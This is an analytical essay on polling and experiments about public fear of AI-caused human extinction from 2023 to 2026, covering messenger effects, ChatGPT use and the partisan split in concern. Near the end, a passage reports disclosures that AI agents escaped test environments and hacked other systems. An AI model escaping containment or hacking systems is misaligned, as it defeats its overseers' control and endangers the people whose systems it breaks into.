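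*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, also varies the speaker and the statement together. American voters read quotations from Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, Sam Altman and others. 60% agreed with the Pope that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI works against the working man and undermines America. The Pope may well have more authority than a senator, but his statement was also much easier to agree with. Showing the Pope's sentence to half the voters under his own name and to the other half under Altman's would have measured the effect of the name.

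Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did vary the messenger separately from the message. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text described AI as either helping the environment or consuming vast amounts of energy, and came from either a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, and the table gives each other group's difference from that average.

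| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average by about 50 points, compared with at most 2 for changing the messenger. Across the many other outcomes, which included support for regulation and plans to use AI, the messenger had a detectable effect only on interest in an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, chance alone would produce about one such result.

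This is the clearest evidence against cue-taking in any of these experiments, but it has an important gap. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so people could have been following scientists equally well in both versions. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test the same claims with no source, or from a company with something to sell. Their result shows that people don't much mind whether they hear from a scientist directly or through the press, but not that they would have believed the same text without any scientist behind it.

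The public may also be less willing to take scientists' word on AI than on other subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national probability panel to compare how Americans saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. However, this could also make a warning from an AI scientist more striking, since a scientist who admits that the field is dangerous confirms what many people already suspect.

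The environmental warning also changed opinions on matters it did not cover. People who read about AI's energy use rated its effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did, although the text was not about human survival. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines, in turn, seemed to affect concern about everyday harms. Together, the two results suggest that months of stories about cheating, fake images and fraud could have made people more likely to call AI a threat to humanity, even if they had never read about extinction.

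Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, also designed an experiment that randomly varied both the content and the source of a media message, using a representative American sample. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This design and the one used by Brodeur and colleagues both separate the source from the content, which is necessary to test cue-taking, but neither deals with extinction. Experiments that attach party labels to messages about AI also isolate a source, but the famous warnings of spring 2023 came from scientists and company heads without such labels.

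AI Impacts came closest to testing a cue from experts about extinction. Of its eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates. The argument was that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. The median estimate before any argument was 11%, so more than half the respondents would have had to become less worried to agree with the experts. A reader of the post suggested that this had happened. If so, people did follow the experts, and were reassured. The signatories of the CAIS statement, by contrast, gave no number, so a reader could imagine that they thought extinction quite likely.

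That argument differed from the other ten in content as well as source, so the result is only suggestive. A better test would show everyone the sentence from the CAIS statement, tell half the sample that Hinton and Altman signed it, and give the other half no names.

### From the survey to the breakfast table

In daily life, a warning has to reach people before it can influence them. Suppose an article raises the share of concerned people by 10 points among those who must read it for a survey. If 40% of the public comes across that article, and half the effect has gone after three days, as Tappin and Hewitt found for party cues, a national poll on the third day would pick up

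10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 points.

Few polls could detect such a small rise. The calculation helps reconcile the experiments with Rethink Priorities' finding, after the CAIS statement, that everyday worry had barely changed since April. The statement could have alarmed many of its readers and still had almost no effect on the national figures.

The figure for reach in that example is invented, and the rate of fading comes from a different kind of message. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Almost no one has measured how long a warning about AI extinction affects people's views. The second Harvard survey came about an hour after the first, and the online experimenters mostly collected answers in the same sitting as the warning.

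Participants in an experiment also have to read a warning to the end, whereas people at home will probably scroll past one they find uncompelling. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of four short messages about AI. Extinction ranked last of six themes on average, and jobs ranked first. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they changed anyone's opinion, and a message can frighten someone who finds it uncompelling.

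A warning may change people's beliefs without changing their behaviour. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment on 993 people in which information about AI's risks to learning shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations. People on average initially thought that AI tools improved quantitative skills, but those who received the information came to think that unrestricted use would damage those skills. Their support for collective restrictions rose, but their demand for the tools stayed virtually the same, perhaps because parents disliked the idea of their own child going without while classmates kept using them. A poll about concern would have recorded a large change despite the steady demand.

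Experiments can also understate the effect warnings had. Each participant typically saw one item once, while someone who followed the news in spring 2023 heard about the subject repeatedly, from Musk, Hinton and Altman and then from colleagues who had read the same stories.

When Hoes and Gilardi began their first study in February 2024, the pause letter was ten months old and the CAIS statement eight. The researchers showed their control group no headlines about AI and extinction, but many people in it must have already seen real ones. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the first ones people saw may have had a larger effect. The Observatory's earliest tests, which began in December 2022, come closest to testing people before the wave of warnings. They recorded an average rise of 6.8 points, compared with 1.3 in AI Impacts' later survey. The difference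 may be due to format, since the Observatory used whole articles and videos while AI Impacts used short arguments, but it is also consistent with each new warning surprising fewer people.

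## Did people react to the chatbots themselves?

In the spring of 2023, far more people had heard of ChatGPT than had used it. Between 14 April and 4 May, YouGov surveyed 34,211 people in the United Kingdom to find ChatGPT users for an experiment, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). Of those surveyed, 82% had never tried ChatGPT, 13% had a free account, and the rest paid for an account or had used someone else's. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July and August, 45% of a Swiss sample had at least tried ChatGPT, but only 15% used it regularly. Fewer than 4% had never heard of it.

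So few people had used the chatbots that direct experience can explain only part of the public's concern. The share of Britons who chose AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose by 10 points between early 2022 and mid-2023. If about 18% had used ChatGPT, more than half of them would have had to change their answer because of it to account for the whole rise. More people had presumably tried it by the mid-2023 poll, but probably not enough to make that plausible.

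A similar calculation works for the United States. In YouGov's poll of 7–11 April, 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 46% of everyone. If users would otherwise have felt as non-users did, their experience explains only 9 of the 46 points, or about a fifth. Non-users could still have been reacting to what they had heard about chatbots.

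### Why were frequent users more worried?

Among Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about extinction, 26 points more than among those who never used them. In a sample of 1,000, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who chose to use AI probably already differed from non-users, though the tools may also have frightened them.

Frequent users were probably younger than non-users, and younger adults in this poll were more concerned (60% of those under 30, against 30% of those aged 65 and over). But age alone could produce a 26-point gap only if nearly all the frequent users were under 30 and nearly all the non-users were 65 or over. In a less extreme hypothetical case, 40% of frequent users and 12% of non-users would be under 30, while 5% of frequent users and 30% of non-users would be 65 or over. If 47% of people aged 30 to 64 were concerned,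 age would then account for about 8 points of the gap.

Careless respondents, who would count as both heavy users and very concerned, could add more. The answers about nuclear weapons limit how common they can have been, because frequent users and non-users were almost equally concerned about those (70% and 69%). Suppose sincere frequent users felt exactly as non-users did, and a share *k* of the group clicked "concerned" every time. To explain the result for AI,

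37 × (1 − *k*) + 100 × *k* = 63,

which makes *k* about 41%. The same careless people would then have raised the group's concern about nuclear weapons to about 82%, which is 12 points more than YouGov found. Careless answers therefore can't explain most of the gap unless sincere AI users were unusually relaxed about nuclear war.

Interest in technology is harder to rule out. A person who believes that machines will soon outthink people has reason both to try a chatbot and to worry about AI. Users were also more likely to have an opinion on the proposed pause in AI development. They were at least as likely as other Americans to be in favour, more likely to be against, and much less likely to be unsure. If non-users also often answered "not sure" about extinction, a smaller share of them would count as concerned, but that wouldn't mean they were more confident that AI was safe.

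In June 2025, YouGov found that Americans who used AI tools at least weekly were more optimistic about AI than Americans as a whole. Of these weekly users, who made up 32% of Americans, 51% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. Among all Americans, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one, so the figures for those who used AI less than weekly must have been about 14% positive and 56% negative.

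Users may still have worried about extinction. The 2025 question was about AI's overall effect on society, and a person can expect cheaper medicine and better software while fearing a small chance of catastrophe. The group had probably changed too, since people who try a chatbot and dislike it tend not to become weekly users, and neither poll can show how using a chatbot affects someone's opinion.

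### A test with ChatGPT

To find out, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom through YouGov, all of whom already had ChatGPT accounts, and randomly decided which of them would use ChatGPT. Between 19 and 28 July 2023, everyone did three short work tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two texts on universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage from a law school admissions test.

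The researchers encouraged 504 of the participants to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes and paid double YouGov's usual rate, with a bonus for the best tenth of each group, so people had a reason to try. After the tasks, participants answered questions about AI, their jobs and government policy.

| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use it | Difference |
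|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% | −10 points |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% | −8 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% | +9 points |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% | +8 points |
| Technology is likely to replace my job within five years | 19% | 16% | −3 points |

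Using ChatGPT made people less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity, probably by between 4 and 16 points. The effect is too large to dismiss as chance, even allowing for the ten or so outcomes the researchers tested. Only the difference on job loss could easily be due to chance.

Haslberger and colleagues had predicted the opposite in their preregistered plan, expecting people who used the technology to fear for their jobs and think worse of it. The vast majority of those who used ChatGPT agreed that it was useful, which may have made AI less frightening. Noticing its shortcomings may have had the same effect. When participants wrote in their own words about AI and work, the ChatGPT group focused slightly more on what the technology could not yet do and slightly less on job losses.

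Some participants may also have given ChatGPT's answers instead of their own. The researchers judged that 37 people in the ChatGPT group, and one in the other group, had used it to write their reply to that open question. If all 37 had also used it to answer the question about humanity, and its answer had always been that AI was not a threat, that would account for less than 4 of the 10 points.

The sample is a more serious limitation. About two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly four-fifths had degrees, because the researchers could only use people who already had ChatGPT accounts. Few were experts, though. About 23% never used ChatGPT, and only 30% used it weekly. The results were much the same without the frequent users. Still, nearly all the participants must have known roughly what a chatbot was, so the experiment can't show how people react to their first one.

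The kind of encounter probably matters as well. Using a chatbot to tidy up an email is reassuring, and people might have felt differently after a conversation like the journalist's with Microsoft's chatbot. The comparison group had also just followed an instruction not to use AI, which may have made AI seem slightly suspect. Everyone answered straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the reassurance lasted.

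If the effect did last and applied to the 18% of people who had used ChatGPT by early May 2023, direct use would have lowered the national share calling AI a threat by about 2 points. It would also mean that American users of AI in YouGov's April poll were more worried than non-users despite their experience with it, because people who were already worried, or inclined to click "concerned", were more likely to use AI.

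The same experiment helps reconcile users' worry in 2023 with users' optimism in 2025. Among people told not to use ChatGPT, 49% saw a serious threat to humanity and 62% expected people like themselves to benefit, so at least a tenth must have believed both.

### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

Several surveys asked the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. The nonprofit Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closest to the subject of extinction. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,232 American adults surveyed in late 2021 with 1,169 surveyed in April and May 2023.

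| AI may be harmful to... | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 69% | 75% |
| People in the USA | 65% | 70% |
| Me personally | 51% | 59% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The largest was in concern about personal harm, which suggests that people were thinking about fraud or their jobs at least as much as human extinction. But the share worried about future generations was already near 70%, so it had less room to grow.

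The only AIMS survey to cover extinction was an additional one of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. In it, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These figures total more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both statements. They may have imagined humans using a controllable AI to kill everyone, or they may have tended to agree with whatever they read.

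Anthis and colleagues also repeated YouGov's extinction question and found that 51.5% were concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's own April poll and 43% in its November poll. The higher figure could reflect a brief scare around the time of the CAIS statement. It could equally reflect the use of different online panels, or a questionnaire that had people thinking about power-seeking machines. A single reading from a different survey isn't enough to tell.

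The supplement gives one reason to doubt that chatbots were what people feared most. On scales from 0 to 100, respondents gave large language models like ChatGPT's an average of 58 for the ability to think analytically and 32 for the ability to have feelings. When the main survey asked about AI in general, the averages were 67 and 37. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) similarly reports that 20% believed some AI was already sentient, while 10% believed ChatGPT was. When people thought about AI, they seem to have had in mind something more lifelike than ChatGPT.

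A smaller study suggests that people can become more impressed by AI without turning against it. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023 about a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can. According to the university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), belief that such a system was possible grew, and so did opposition to giving it human rights. Opinion on whether anyone should build it did not change significantly, and both samples were weakly in favour.

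However, Jones and Skiena had to change survey platforms because Google closed the one they had used in 2021. Their second sample came from Prolific, whose members may be more comfortable with technology, and this could have hidden a fall in support. Opinion was much less favourable in the AIMS supplement, where 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. AI that is smarter than people probably sounds more threatening than AI that can do what they do, and a question about a ban brings danger to mind, unlike a question about building something.

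The Swiss survey found a clearer change in opinion. Baumann and colleagues questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They described seven decisions that AI might make, such as granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. The average share answering "not acceptable at all" across the seven decisions rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose from 18% to 26%.

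None of the seven decisions involved a chatbot, so people had become warier of AI in areas where they had no new experience of it. But the survey gives no evidence about fear of extinction, because Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of existing systems and their obvious successors, and to disregard "unrealistic" machines that surpass human intelligence, naming Skynet and HAL 9000 as examples.

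The largest shift came among American local officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country between then and 2100 rose from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting a positive one fell from 37% to 22%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%.

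Yet the officials' answers about particular effects, such as jobs, surveillance, mental health and the risk of war between great powers, showed no statistically significant change, partly because the main analysis counted "I don't know" as neutral. When the researchers instead used a statistical model to estimate what the officials who gave that answer would have said, combined measures of AI's effects became more negative. Still, the change in general outlook was much easier to detect than any change in a specific fear. Monmouth's polls had shown a similar pattern among the public by January 2023. Hatz and colleagues did not ask the officials about extinction.

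### The product and its publicity

These changes may not be due to ChatGPT. It was released between the two rounds of each survey, but a great deal of AI news also came out in that period, and the second round of each survey began after the pause letter.

| Survey | First round | Second round | Question about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | November–December 2021 | April–May 2023 | Only in the 2023 supplement |
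| Jones and Skiena | March 2021 | April 2023 | None |
| Swiss public | January–February 2022 | July–August 2023 | None |
| US local officials | Spring 2022 | May–June 2023 | None |

The change between two rounds is a sum:

change = effect of using chatbots + effect of news about them + effect of warnings + everything else.

A survey measures only the total effect, which many different combinations of causes could produce. One other possible cause dates from the summer of 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued publicly that one of the company's chatbots was sentient and lost his job. That story came after the first rounds of AIMS, Jones and Skiena's study and the Swiss survey, and it could have unsettled people before ChatGPT existed.

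Product releases also generate news. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier analysis that found newspaper headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, with regional newspapers accounting for much of the change. In Switzerland, AI's share of all news roughly tripled. A Swiss respondent who had never opened ChatGPT could have become suspicious of AI from reading the newspaper alone, and the survey would count that as a change since ChatGPT.

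To isolate the effect of using chatbots, a researcher would interview the same people before and after the release and calculate

(users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before).

If both groups read similar news and would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect of the news. The four surveys can't provide these figures because each round had different respondents. Even a perfect version of this comparison couldn't separate the effect of news about chatbots from that of the warnings by Hinton, Altman and others, since the same articles often carried both.

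The Swiss results allow a rough comparison, because Baumann and colleagues report changes for groups that probably differed in how much they used ChatGPT. Acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education. It fell significantly among women for five of the seven decisions, and among men for only one. In the United Kingdom, men and graduates were overrepresented among people with ChatGPT accounts. If the same was true in Switzerland, the people with the most direct experience of chatbots became the least hostile to AI, as the British experiment would suggest, while those who turned against it were more often people who had only heard or read about it.

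## Did concern divide by party, as cue-taking theory predicts?

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute found Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) almost equally concerned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. By 2026 there was a large gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov reported that September that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

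Chance is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. A YouGov survey of the usual size, about 1,100 people, might include 300 liberals and 350 conservatives. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 8 points for random samples, and perhaps 10 after weighting.

Zaller's RAS model predicts that concern will divide by party once party leaders send opposing messages. If those messages caused the partisan gap, the gap should have opened after leaders took their positions.

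### When did the gap open?

Concern about human extinction from AI still differed little by party in early March 2025, when 38% of Democrats, 38% of independents and 35% of Republicans said they were concerned (YouGov, 2025). But Republicans were already more likely to be "not at all concerned", at 29% compared with 16% of Democrats.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in June 2025. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.) Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, and in 2023 they led Democrats by 59% to 46%. Over the next two years, concern fell nine points among Republicans and rose five among Democrats.

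Concern rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Among Democrats it rose from 31% to 46%, the same 15 points as in the whole country, so Republican concern must have risen by about as much. The RAS model predicts that the parties will move together when warnings are not associated with either one, although the arrival of chatbots could also have caused the rise.

In August 2025, Democrats were not yet clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. In a YouGov (2025) poll that month, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as one of up to three likely causes of human extinction. The limit of three may have lowered the Democratic figure, because 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. But on a question without that limit, Republicans also felt more negative about AI in general, by 43% to 34%. Both differences on AI are close to what chance could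 produce.

Two months later, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The study covered 16 possible harms, and its data are from October 2025, according to Travis M.'s technical report.

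Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in polls from early 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 19–23 March, a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Democrats were also somewhat more likely to think AI was developing too fast in Economist/YouGov polls reported in May (YouGov, 2026) and at the start of June (YouGov, 2026).

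| Date | Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | At least somewhat concerned about a threat to the human race | 75% | 78% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 38% | 35% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | AI is a likely cause of extinction | 12% | 18% |
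| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| 19–23 March 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |

Democrats therefore seem to have become more concerned than Republicans between October 2025 and February 2026, although the shift began earlier. The size of the gap is harder to establish because it depends on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the parties were 21 points apart on being very concerned, but only 11 points apart when people who were somewhat concerned are included (89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans).

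### The questions YouGov repeated

The polls in the table mostly used different questions, so they can't show exactly how much the gap grew. YouGov asked some identical questions in March 2025 and between 31 March and 2 April 2026. The share of all adults concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 45% between the two surveys (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's question about AI's effects on society allows a comparison by party.

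| Expect AI to affect society negatively | March 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 51% |
| Republicans | 39% | 41% |
| People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 | 49% | 50% |
| People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 | 39% | 41% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 2 points to 10, but the gap between Harris and Trump voters was 10 points in 2025 and 9 in 2026. If party loyalty had been driving people apart, the voters should have separated too. The margin of error on a change in a gap combines the margins for all four groups involved:

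√(4.9² + 5.4² + 5.2² + 5.5²) ≈ 10.5 points.

Weighting would increase the sampling error further, so the 8-point widening of the gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance. Respondents also chose words to describe their feelings about AI, and Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to choose "concerned" in both 2025 and 2026. These repeated questions show very little new division between the parties in the year to April 2026.

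The overall rise in concern about extinction also doesn't look mainly partisan. Concern rose eight points between March 2025 and spring 2026, and six of those points had come by June 2025, when YouGov (2025) found 43% concerned and Pew found the parties level.

### What had party leaders been telling people?

Republican leaders took a clear position early in 2025. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which moved federal policy towards fewer regulations, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*.

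Other Republicans sent different cues. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed block on state AI laws. In September Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI systems.

Democratic cues were mixed as well. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a halt to new data centres that December. A voter following the news would have learned that the Trump administration wanted AI built quickly, but would have found it harder to name either party's position on extinction.

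Opinion did not follow these cues quickly. About three weeks after Vance's speech, YouGov found the parties level. About three weeks after the Action Plan, it found that Republicans felt more negative about AI than Democrats did. Democrats were not clearly ahead until a year after Vance's speech. This order is compatible with cue-taking only if the process was slow and people needed to hear the message many times.

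Republican concern in Pew's polls fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025. The administration's cues in early 2025 may already have contributed, but the fall could equally have begun in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, suggests why party cues may have been slow to work. It found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and another 42% were unsure about it. Many Republicans had apparently not received a cue on AI that they could adopt.

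Republicans who had received a cue from Trump did not necessarily accept it. In the same poll, 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, but only 18% put innovation first themselves. At least 24% of Republicans therefore believed Trump favoured innovation and did not share that priority. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first, compared with 80% of Democrats. People tend to approve of "safety" in the abstract, so the question may understate how far Republicans would follow Trump on a particular law.

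The RAS model also predicts that party division is widest among people who follow a subject closely. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. That difference would support the model if Democrats accounted for most of it, but Quinnipiac's tables give knowledge and party separately, so they don't show whether this is the case.

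### Why did liberals change and conservatives stay put?

A steady figure for conservatives doesn't mean that nothing affected them. Suppose that news about AI raised everyone's concern by *n* points, while party cues raised liberals' concern by *p* points and lowered conservatives' by the same amount. To match YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026,

*n* + *p* = 19 and *n* − *p* = −1,

which gives *n* = 9 and *p* = 10. On this account, conservatives stayed at about 45% because two effects of similar size cancelled out. But the equations assume that the cues worked equally on both sides. The figures fit just as well if the news frightened only liberals and party cues did nothing.

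Independents offer a rough comparison because they have no party leader to follow. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 42% of independents were very concerned about AI, compared with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. If independents show roughly what opinion would be without party cues, Republicans had moved further from it than Democrats had, which fits the idea that Republican leaders' optimism reduced their supporters' concern. But independents are an imperfect comparison group, because many of them lean towards a party.

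People may also have responded to who was president, even without any cue about AI. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Biden was in office, but Democrats overtook them under Trump. Concern about the federal deficit had shifted between the parties in much the same way from Bush to Obama. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Democrat who had no confidence in the government could become more afraid of AI without hearing a Democratic leader discuss it.

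Cue-taking and distrust of the president would be easier to tell apart under a Democratic president who also favoured rapid development. Democrats should become less worried if they followed their leader, and Republicans should become more worried if they had only been relying on their trust in Trump, though both could happen at once.

Older political values probably contributed as well. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% to 39%) and on economic inequality (70% to 44%), while Republicans were more concerned about moral values (75% to 63%). The gap on human extinction was only 9 points. Liberals who disliked AI for its energy use or its effect on wages might also have become more willing to call it a threat to humanity, as people did in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment.

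### A second wave of warnings

In September 2026 many experts again warned the public. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman and Musk endorsed it.

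These cues were stronger in one respect than those of 2023, when the CAIS statement gave no probability and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. The newer ones also came from people who were not all identified with one party. Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024, so conservatives heard the warning from at least one familiar ally.

Pollsters responded within days. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Several American polls followed.

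| Poll | Date (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Published 16 September | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |
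| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

These results show that the public was worried in September, but not that anything that happened that month caused the worry. Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared with the 45% in YouGov's spring survey, because Quinnipiac's wording was much milder. In the Politico poll, people rated how likely an outcome was, and the Economist/YouGov question covered every kind of risk.

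A question that Quinnipiac repeated is better evidence. It asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Effect on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion had soured by 11 points in the year before the warnings, and then barely changed. If the September sample was about as large as the March one, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change in general pessimism could have been anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. A large increase is therefore very unlikely.

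Rethink Priorities found something similar just after the CAIS statement. Both findings have the same weakness, because a question about daily life can miss a new fear of extinction.

YouGov's extinction question comes closer to the subject, but it doesn't show a clear jump either. If liberals made up a quarter of adults, and everyone else was as concerned as conservatives were, the national figure in September would have been

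0.25 × 61 + 0.75 × 44 ≈ 48%.

That is 3 points above the spring figure, well within the margin of error. Moderates may have been more concerned than conservatives, which would make the rise larger. Much of the increase among liberals could also have come before September, since the comparison is with 2023.

Other evidence suggests that concern rose somewhat. YouGov's report on the poll of 18–21 September had a headline about concerns "rising quickly". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its polling to the week's warnings. Both titles refer to AI's risks or impact in general, including jobs and false information as well as extinction.

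In October, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov had found 65% at the start of June, but two pollsters with different panels can get similar figures by chance. Even YouGov's own figure had dropped from 71% to 65% within three weeks in the spring. The answers in the 71% poll add up to 100% with no one unsure, while those in the 65% poll leave out 12%, so an extra answer option could explain the whole drop.

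A better test may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which asked about 1,300 adults its core AI questions in February and March 2026 and asked a similar number in June and July. It uses a probability-based panel and reports the answers by party. Both surveys came before the September warnings, so a third survey with the same questions could show whether Democrats and Republicans responded differently to them.

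### Were people reacting to events?

In 2026, news about AI systems gave people new reasons to worry that didn't depend on cues from experts. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The subject was in the news in September, when the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

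Such an event is hard to separate from the warnings about it because almost everyone hears of it second-hand, as they did with the Microsoft chatbot in 2023. A report of an actual break-in may still persuade people who would not be persuaded by a prediction.

If escaped agents were the main cause, people should have become more afraid of AI acting on its own than of people misusing it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, human misuse was still the more common worry, but fear of autonomous agents could have risen a lot, since there is no earlier poll result to compare. Answers about daily harm stayed flat, which is evidence against a strong effect from the warnings, or from what people had heard about the agents by then, at least on their general view of AI.

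Everyday experience better explains the earlier growth in pessimism about AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, before Coxon resigned, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. These changes don't show that using AI made people more pessimistic, since the people who started using it may not be the ones who became pessimistic.

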